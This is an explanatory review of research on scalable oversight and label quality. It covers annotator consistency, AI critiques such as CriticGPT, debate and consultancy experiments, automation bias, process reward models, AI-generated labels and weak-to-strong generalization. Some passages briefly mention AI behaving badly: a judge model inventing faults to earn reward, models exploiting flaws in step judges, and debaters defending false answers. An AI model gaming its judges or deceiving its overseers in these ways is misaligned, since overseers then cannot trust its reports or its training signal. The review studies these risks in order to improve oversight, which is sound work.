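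The 7% estimate of the AI's error rate may be too low. The researcher who set the gold labels had read the AI's comments, and the AI's scores were closer to these labels than to the average of the experts' first ratings. If the AI's true error rate was above 18.5%, the experts' verdicts would be worth following after all.

#### Noticing an error without changing a rating

The experts could also revise their own scores after seeing the AI's, but they rarely did. They changed 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad score without acting on it.

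That isn't necessarily a failure, because an expert who gave a sound rating has no reason to change it after seeing a wrong one from the AI. But if developers keep only the final ratings, they lose most of the evidence that the expert noticed something wrong. Asking experts directly whether the AI's score is right preserves that evidence.

The experts' first ratings also show that teaching experience can't replace subject knowledge. One video about cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI judge found the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, including one who commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

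### How stable are people's preferences?

Questions of taste or values have no independent gold label, but researchers can still check whether annotators agree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did this with two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Both used scales of about 100 points. PRISM dates from 2024, so its answers come from old models, but that matters less for testing whether the same person gives the same score twice.

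PRISM found 683 cases in which one person had scored two identical or nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and zero to a request with the same meaning. Across three such pairs, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points, although 71% stayed within 15.

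These contradictions can have different causes. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference, usually because the exchange was as empty as the greeting. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive the second time. The researchers classified the cases themselves and looked only at contradictory ratings, so the counts don't show how common each cause is among ratings in general.

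In PluriHarms, averaging over many annotators did not cancel out their inconsistency. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

This doesn't prove that the consistent annotators were right. The scale stops at 100, so someone who gives nearly every request 100 will be very consistent, and the link between consistency and strictness may come partly from that limit. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models. But their result shows that a developer's choice of which annotators to keep can change which requests count as harmful in the data.

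Developers could not easily screen out inconsistent annotators, because age, politics, personality and similar traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. The researchers suggest repeating a few items during the work instead. But repeating items can't reveal differences in interpretation. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may be consistent even though their labels measure different things. To find such differences, developers would have to ask annotators how they understand the instructions.

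Comparisons may be more reliable than scores here. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested both methods on aesthetic judgements. Each person's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when annotators compared items in pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items one at a time. On the five-point scale, some people gave the highest or lowest score to 10% of items and others to 81%. Comparisons avoid these differences in how people use a scale, although annotators who often declared a tie agreed less with the group.

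## Experiments on judgement with AI help

Annotators who can't recognise a wrong answer on their own may be able to with help from a model. The model can list an answer's faults, reply to the annotator's questions, or argue against another model while the annotator decides which is right. Researchers have tested all three kinds of help, mostly with models from 2022 to 2024.

AI help has to make people more accurate than they are alone and more accurate than they would be if they always accepted the model's answer. People who are right 55% of the time alone could gain 20 percentage points just by copying a model that is right 75% of the time.

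### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to critique such summaries. In one example, the narrator of a story praises a king and finally thanks "Minecraft Steve". A summary of the setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the story takes place in a video game. Someone skimming the story could easily miss this, but could confirm the critique in seconds.

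In the experiment, annotators listed every fault they could find in summaries. In half of the conditions they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries came from people who had deliberately hidden a fault and recorded what it was, so the researchers could check whether annotators found it. Annotators found the hidden fault 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques.

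The people who had hidden the faults also judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 73% of the critiques that annotators wrote alone and 71% of those written with help. But annotators wrote more critiques with help, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 (calculated from the acceptance rates).

Annotators who had the model's help clearly did better than people working alone. It is unknown whether they also did better than they would have by deferring to the model, because the experiment had no condition that used the model's critiques without an annotator. Annotators edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so the model may have produced much of the gain.

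A critique that lists no faults is also weak evidence that an answer is sound. Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to tell that a summary was flawed with their ability to name the flaw. Even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques.

### Critiques of code

Two years later, OpenAI trained a stronger critic for computer programs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe this model, CriticGPT, which belongs to the GPT-4 family. They needed programs with known bugs, so they paid annotators to insert some:

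1. An annotator edits a program written by ChatGPT so that it contains a subtle bug.
2. The annotator describes the bug as if they had found it in a review, and checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
3. Annotators rate several critiques of the altered program without being told their source. They record whether each one caught the known bug and whether it invented problems.
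4. CriticGPT learns from these ratings through a reward model and reinforcement learning.

One program was supposed to create several separate lists. The altered version created several references to a single list, so a change made through one would show up in all of them. The code looks reasonable, and a reader who doesn't know how Python handles lists would probably approve it.

For comparison, annotators reviewed programs without help. They came from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT and the ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the annotators did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the annotators wrote shorter reviews, and then because of gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty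 of the bugs. They also think that some people could outperform these models.

Other annotators started from a review that CriticGPT had written. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. Their reviews covered the serious problems much better than reviews by people working alone, but no better than CriticGPT's. Their main improvement on CriticGPT's reviews was to include fewer invented problems and trivial complaints, though still more than people working alone did.

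#### More bugs or fewer false alarms

That contribution matters because a critic that lists more problems finds more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. The figures below are invented. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, so accepting every program is right 80% of the time.

| Who or what decides | Bugs caught | Good programs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; accept everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% |
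| Cautious critic | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 82% |
| Thorough critic | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 64% |
| Thorough critic, with an annotator who dismisses three quarters of its false alarms | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 88% |

The thorough critic does more harm than good on its own, but it becomes the best option in the table when the annotator can dismiss most of its false alarms. This relies on the principle, which Leike defends, that confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one. The advantage disappears if the annotator believes the invented bugs.

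McAleese and colleagues found a real example of this effect. They could adjust CriticGPT to list more or fewer problems, but settings that caught more real problems also produced more false complaints. Annotators working with CriticGPT struck a better balance between the two than the model alone did at any setting. The researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

They also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The comparison isn't quite fair, since CriticGPT had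 already picked out the suspicious answers, and some reviewers may have believed faults that it invented. But the result suggests that many errors remained in the data after one careful reading.

The programs were short, and bugs that people insert differ from those that models make. The researchers also didn't train a model on the improved reviews, so they only assumed that catching more bugs would improve training.

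### Conversation with a model

A conversation lets the annotator decide what to bring up, while a critique leaves that to the model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer hard multiple-choice questions by chatting with an unreliable 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic.

One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other asked about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. The model had the whole story. Participants could ask anything and restart the conversation whenever they suspected the model was producing arguments for an earlier mistake. Some asked for definitions before asking for an answer, so that a false answer wouldn't influence them. Others put each option to the model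 as a separate true-or-false question, or asked for a quotation and looked it up in the story.

With the model's help, the participants scored about 75% on the exam questions and 77% on the stories. Alone, they scored 57% and 49%. The model alone scored 57% and 59% when asked directly, and 66% and 67% with the best prompting method tested.

The experiment was small, though. Five people worked on each of two sets of 100 questions, and Bowman and colleagues left out the best person in each group because that person had beaten the model without help. The model was therefore likely to help the remaining eight. They also learned the right answer after every question, so they could see which ways of questioning the model worked. Annotators rarely get such feedback when nobody can check the answers.

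#### Questioning the model or knowing the answer

The participants may have done well because they exposed the model's mistakes, or because they knew things it didn't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations to find out which. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). A second dataset from the same team showed a larger gap. This fits a simple rule in which people answer the questions they know and copy the model on the rest.

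A rough calculation shows how far this rule could go. Suppose people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess among four options on the others. Their score alone is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 57.2% means that k is about 43%. If they now copy the model on the remaining 57%, and it gets 57.2% of those right, their score becomes

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%.

The actual score was 75.4%. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, but the actual score was 76.8%, so participants probably gained something else from the conversation, such as relevant quotations. The reanalysis also found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on the stories.

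This doesn't prove that people followed the rule. They may have sent more messages about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. The calculation also favours the rule, because it assumes that people always recognise what they know and that the model does no better on the questions they find easy. Recchia and colleagues say only that knowledge the model lacked likely contributed to the result.

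If they are right, the advantage will shrink as models learn more. With a model that gets 95% of the questions right, the same rule would raise the score to only about 97%. Even that gain would vanish if people were wrong about 5% of the answers they thought they knew. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that 45% of the initial answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

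### Harder questions and a more accurate model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about surgery and other areas of medicine, two branches of law, and Lojban, an invented language. Most participants knew little about these topics. Each question had two possible answers.

In one experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four. Participants first gave their own estimate, then questioned the model for as long as they liked, and finally gave a new estimate. Half of them also read arguments by the model for both answers before the conversation.

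In the other experiment, which gave people more time and better evidence, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a first impression, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. For a question about translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", for example, the list included two Lojban verbs to look up. A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer.

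| Experiment | People without AI | Model alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% | 57%, or 66% with the best prompting | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | 49% | 59%, or 67% with the best prompting | 77% |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, web research | 73% | 75% | 74%, or 73% with a research list |

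In the conversation experiment, people improved on their own first answers but did significantly worse than the model. In the web experiment, all the approaches gave nearly the same accuracy. The research list didn't help, perhaps because experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to be useful. Scores varied greatly among the ten people without AI. Two of them got about 90% and 88% right, better than any of the 106 who had seen the model's answers, while two others got 50% and 58%.

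In the conversation experiment, the model was wrong on one question per participant, and 72 of the 192 participants still ended with the right answer to it, a rough detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which is the false-alarm rate. By the formula derived earlier, using the participants' answers instead of the model's would improve accuracy only if the model were wrong more than about 32% of the time, and it was wrong 25% of the time.

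Even 37.5% overstates their skill at finding errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the participant could have copied it. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or did both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong.

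#### Arguments for both answers

Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Overall, people who read the arguments scored 73% and those who didn't scored 69%, but the difference in improvement was not statistically significant. The researchers had not planned to analyse the model's wrong answers separately, so that analysis needs repeating.

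The arguments also made people less inclined to follow the model in general. By the earlier formula, the arguments could therefore do more harm than good when the model is nearly always right.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Two biases make people bad at checking machines' answers. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who expects the model to be right may show both by trusting its answer and then looking for reasons to agree.

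The web experiment appears to show confirmation bias. After 20 minutes of research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when it was wrong. This was also true of later participants, whom the researchers offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Confidence did rise less for wrong answers than for right ones, so participants' research helped somewhat.

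Even an unbiased person could reasonably become somewhat more confident. Suppose a wrong answer makes ten claims, one of them false, while a right answer makes ten true claims. A checker who starts out 75% confident that an answer is right, then picks three of its claims at random and finds them all true, should become about 81% confident. But the checker will find the false claim in 30% of wrong answers and reject them, so average confidence across all wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%.

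In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, despite the extra time and access to sources. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the answer, even a part that had little to do with the conclusion. Misleading web pages could have had a similar effect, since the questions had also misled GPT-4.

Asking annotators for their own answer before they see the model's may help. Bowman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that teams do worse when the AI gives its answer and reasons before the person has tried the problem. But participants in the web experiment also recorded an opinion first, and for most of them it can have been little more than a guess, because they had no relevant knowledge. Answering first probably helps only people who can make a real attempt at the problem.

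Even when the model's answer is hidden, an annotator who knows that the model is very capable may guess what it would say and start from that guess.

### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposing sides so that annotators don't hear only one. Each copy earns a reward for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Barnes and Christiano later tested debate with human debaters, and their results put that assumption in doubt.

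Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. The researchers assign the advocate the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people deciding whether to accept one model's answer are in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But a useful model is right far more than half the time, so consultancy in these experiments is unusually easy to beat.

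In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues held debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read but the judge had not. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debating team. In other rounds, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

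Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a larger study with the same kind of story. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each turn in the argument, and a separate step selected the most persuasive one. The researchers started with 30 human judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions well.

| Debaters and judges | No help | One advocate | Debate |
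|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people debating, people judging | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debating, people judging | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo debating, people judging | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo debating, a model judging | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The "about 50%" reflects the judges' estimates before the debate, which were nearly always close to even. Debate beat consultancy in three of the four rows. The exception was GPT-4 in 2023, which repeated quotations and seldom answered its opponent's points. It also argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges did better in those cases than when it defended the right answer.

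About half of the judges' mistakes in human consultancies happened because they couldn't get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest advocate. In a debate, the opponent can supply it. The mistakes in human debates had causes that were easier to correct. In 46% of these mistakes, the honest debater overlooked useful evidence, and in 33% the judge ended the debate before anyone could answer a false claim.

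Debate may also work better than consultancy when models are persuasive. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. A more persuasive advocate for a wrong answer makes the judge's task harder, but in a debate the advocate for the right answer is more persuasive too.

The judges' confidence also helped show which verdicts were likely to be right. In one form of debate, judges reported at least 75% confidence on about two thirds of the questions and were right on 94% of those. Developers could accept such verdicts and send the rest to a more reliable judge.

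#### Debate and the deference baseline

A judge who always copies the consultant is right 50% of the time by design. A fairer baseline is the accuracy of a model that reads the story and answers directly. In the study by Khan and colleagues, this model was right 92.5% of the time, while people judging debates were right 88% of the time. The small gap means little because the two figures come from different samples of questions, but there is no sign that judging debates was more accurate than accepting the model's direct answer.

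Debate is meant for cases in which developers can't trust the model's direct answer. The experiments imitated such cases by instructing honest models to defend false answers. Khan and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether the results would carry over to models that are deceptive to begin with.

#### Why hidden passages may flatter debate

In all of these experiments, the judges couldn't see a text that they could easily have understood. Every genuine quotation gave them new information, and a single sentence could sometimes settle the question. Debate may have worked mainly because it showed them the right sentences. An annotator looking at a research-level proof can already see every line but can't follow it, and more quotations from the proof won't change that.

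The judges could also rely on a quotation checker that was always accurate. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Such a checker can't verify much of the information a model uses, because that information comes from training and has no passage to quote.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested whether debate helps a model judge answers on nine kinds of task. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were usually weaker models. When only the debaters could read the passage a question was about, judges did better with debate than answering alone, but they did better still when they could read the passage themselves. On tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering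 alone.

In another version of the experiment, the advocate chose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. Without an opponent, it convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge followed the advocate less often, which lowered accuracy slightly when the advocate was right and raised it a lot when the advocate was wrong. Debate therefore raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so whether it beats deferring to the model again depends on how often the model is wrong.

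These judges were models, which may have had little practice at judging debates, so people might do better. But newer work with people also casts doubt on the idea that truth is easier to defend. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that models arguing for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their own view. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only to people who were already confident of the truth. An annotator judging an answer beyond their knowledge is usually unsure.

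Those conversations had no opponent to refute the false claims, so they did not test debate directly. No one has answered the question in realistic conditions. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment in which human judges did better with a scalable oversight method than by consulting a modern model that chose its own answer.

### Teams and their stronger member

Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) that found a similar pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The team usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but better than either alone when the person was stronger.

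This fits the earlier formula if people who are worse at the task than the AI reject too many of its good answers, as they did in the conversation experiment.

The results differed by task, with teams losing accuracy on decisions but gaining when they created something, such as a text. Choosing between two answers is a decision, while editing one is closer to creation, so editing may be a better use of an annotator's time. The meta-analysis can't confirm this for annotation, because its experiments covered many other kinds of work. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall gain or loss, and all of them predate today's models.

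### What AI reviewers miss

A person working with a strong AI reviewer can beat the AI alone only by finding errors it misses or dismissing false ones it reports. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured what current systems miss by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Some errors altered a statement, and others removed information a reader would need, such as how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

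The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst found 30. Running the same model three times found no more errors, but different systems missed different ones, and all the systems together found 93. Developers could therefore get much of the benefit of a second reviewer by adding a different model.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements, but no human reviewers took part, so people might have missed the same omissions.

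The experiment also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about seven for each of the 71 planted errors it found. The other comments may have been real faults in the original papers, trivial complaints or made-up problems. An AI judge matched the comments to the errors and Litvak checked only samples, so the exact scores are uncertain.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such comments are right. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals, written by the journals' human reviewers or by AI. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's best-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct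 ones were more often significant and well supported.

The comparison favoured the AI reviewers in one respect. The researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine. A reviewer who reports only the strongest points will usually get a higher average rating.

Human reviewers still contributed more variety, with pairs of them overlapping in only 3% of their criticisms, compared with 21% for pairs of AI reviewers. Different models evidently miss different things, as Litvak found, but they differ less than people do. Another human reviewer is therefore more likely than another AI to raise something new, though the new point may be wrong or unimportant.

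Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from not understanding a specialty's methods well, losing track of material in long papers and their supplements, or treating minor issues as serious. A specialist who knows that a method is standard in the field can quickly reject a mistaken objection to it. Checking whether a detail reported as missing is in the supplement takes less expertise but more time.

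## Training experiments: which labels make better models

More accurate labels don't guarantee a better model, and McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether their improved reviews would produce one. The direct test is to train copies of a model on labels from different sources and compare the results.

### Step labels and final-answer labels

A final-answer label marks a whole solution right or wrong, while step labels also show where it goes wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two at OpenAI on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They trained two AI judges from GPT-4, one on about 800,000 step labels that annotators had given to 75,000 solutions, and the other on final answers, which a program could check. Each judge then picked the best of many solutions to each new problem.

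The judge trained on step labels picked a correct answer for 78% of the problems, well ahead of both the final-answer judge and a majority vote among the solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the final-answer judge and 61.3% for the majority vote.

The step judge scores a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 99% give a score of 90%, but if one of them is at 20%, the score falls to 18%. A final-answer judge has to infer which step made a solution fail, because its labels don't identify the step. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so another "wrong" label adds little information.

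The two judges were trained on different solutions, so this comparison is uneven. Lightman and colleagues repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions, which the large step judge labeled in place of annotators. Step labels produced the better judge at every amount of data tested.

The annotators saw the correct final answer to every problem, which isn't always available. They could start only after matching the researchers' gold labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers later used hidden test questions to identify annotators whose work had slipped.

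#### Choosing solutions that fool the judge

Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators solutions that the current judge rated highly but which ended in a wrong answer. The judge must be mistaken about at least one step in such a solution, so a person's label corrects that mistake. A random solution often contains only errors the judge already recognises.

In the experiment with smaller models, a label on a solution chosen for being convincing was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The labels were simulated, though, and people may make more mistakes on convincing solutions. Choosing solutions this way also requires a known final answer.

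#### Step labels without annotators

Step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. One is Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model finishes a solution several times from a given step. If any attempt reaches the right answer, the step counts as correct. But a model can recover from a wrong step or reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the step then gets the wrong label.

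*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 7-billion-parameter judges trained on three kinds of step label. One test, ProcessBench, requires a judge to find the first wrong step in a solution or decide that there is none. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In the second test, each judge picked one of eight solutions.

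| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking a right answer from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were clearly best for finding errors, even though there were fewer of them, but they came last on the second test. Someone who ran only the second test might have concluded that human step labels weren't worth the money. But that test counts only final answers, so it doesn't penalise a judge for accepting bad reasoning that reaches the right number. The differences between the judges on that test were also small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three.

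Newer judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict need far fewer step labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), 8,000 step labels were enough for such a judge to beat conventional judges trained on orders of magnitude more.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a judge without step labels. The judge reasons about a solution, labels each step and then decides whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on that last decision. Training on just 3,200 labelled solutions raised the ProcessBench score of a judge with 4 billion parameters from 60.3 to 85.2.

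This is far above the 56.5 for human step labels, but the two judges started from different models, and the newer model already scored above 56.5 before this training. A fairer comparison used another 4-billion-parameter model, which reached 61.7 with Monte Carlo labels and 77.7 with the new method.

Fan and colleagues explain the result with information theory. The judge's reasoning must carry at least this much information about which steps are correct:

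uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty due to the judge's errors − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step's correctness is known.

Suppose a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is one bit of uncertainty. A judge who errs 10% of the time reduces that to at most 0.47 bits. If knowing whether each step is right would still leave 0.1 bits, the judge's reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. This minimum is lower when steps and outcomes are only loosely linked. Agents can succeed despite a bad step, and on tests of agents the same model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

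These experiments measured how well judges find errors or pick solutions, but they didn't train a model to produce better solutions. That is a harder test because a model trained directly against a step judge can learn to exploit the judge's flaws, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns.

### Comparisons by people and by AI judges

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google took existing human comparisons of Reddit summaries and chatbot replies, and had PaLM 2 Large, a model from 2023, compare the same pairs. They then trained separate reward models on the human and AI comparisons, and used each to train a small version of PaLM 2 as the answering model.

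The AI judge compared each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first. It worked from short instructions, though developers can also give a judge a written set of principles, called a constitution. People who didn't know the labels' source would be the natural test of the results, and the researchers had human evaluators rank or rate the trained models' answers:

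| Test | Trained on human comparisons | Trained on AI comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant, and evaluators liked the two models equally when comparing them directly. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The AI judge's advantage on harmlessness may partly reflect inconsistent human labels, since Anthropic had largely let crowdworkers decide what "harmless" meant.

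A model can evidently identify better answers than it usually writes, so the judge didn't need to be larger than the model it trained. When the two were the same size, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. In another experiment, a model scored its own helpful replies during training, and evaluators preferred the trained model's replies to the original's 66% of the time.

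Evaluators' preferences were the only measure of quality here, so a model that had become more convincing but no more accurate could still have done well. The tasks were also easy to judge by today's standards.

### Deciding which items people should see

Lee and colleagues also trained on human and AI comparisons together, but found no improvement over human comparisons alone. A mixture may work better with routing, which means choosing the items where human labels help most and having people label only those.

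It isn't enough to send people whatever the AI judge finds difficult, because they may do even worse on some of those comparisons. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 comparisons. The AI judge is right on 95% of the 700 everyday questions, and annotators are right on 90%. On the 150 questions about local customs, the judge is right on 60% and annotators on 80%. On the 150 long proofs, the judge is right on 70% and annotators on 55%.

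| Who labels what | Human labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge labels everything | 0 | 86.0% |
| Annotators label everything | 1,000 | 83.3% |
| Annotators label customs and proofs | 300 | 86.8% |
| Annotators label customs only | 150 | 89.0% |

The judge is weak on proofs, but the annotators are weaker, so sending proofs to the annotators wastes money and lowers accuracy. A good routing rule has to compare the annotators' accuracy with the judge's on each kind of item. Developers can measure both on a sample with gold labels.

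In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a given mixture of human and AI comparisons, then chose the mixture with the highest predicted performance. This method can favour items that are useful for training even if humans and AI are about equally accurate on them.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained an AI judge to grade mathematical proofs. Experts first scored a sample of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judge learned to predict their scores. But the judge could earn full reward for a correct score even if it invented the faults it reported. Experts therefore also graded the judge's written analyses, and a second judge learned from those grades to check whether reported faults were real.

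The two judges then labelled new proofs together:

1. The first judge analyses a proof several times.
2. The second judge checks each reported fault several times, and a majority decides whether it is real.
3. If enough of the harshest analyses hold up, the proof gets their score. If no fault holds up, it gets full marks.
4. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Experts see only the cases that the judges can't settle. DeepSeek used no new human labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels matched experts' judgement well, but they give no figure.

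The rule can miss errors that the judge consistently overlooks. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, independently of the others, all 16 will miss it only about 3% of the time. But if the judge can't recognise that kind of flaw, every analysis will miss it, and the proof will get full marks without an expert seeing it. Sending experts a random sample of proofs with full marks would help expose such flaws.

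### Labels from a weaker supervisor

Even when people are less accurate than a model, the model might learn from their labels which task to do, then use its own knowledge to do it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with a small model in place of human annotators. They trained the small model on gold labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the strong model directly on gold labels to get a ceiling for comparison.

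Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model).

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. If the strong model reaches 75% after training on weak labels, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 50%. A PGR of zero means that the strong model is no better than the weak model.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reinforce the strong model's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest model, the change raised the median share of the gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%.

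Results were much worse on the task closest to annotators' work, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. The PGR there was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. In the example above, a PGR of 10% would raise accuracy only from 60% to 63%.

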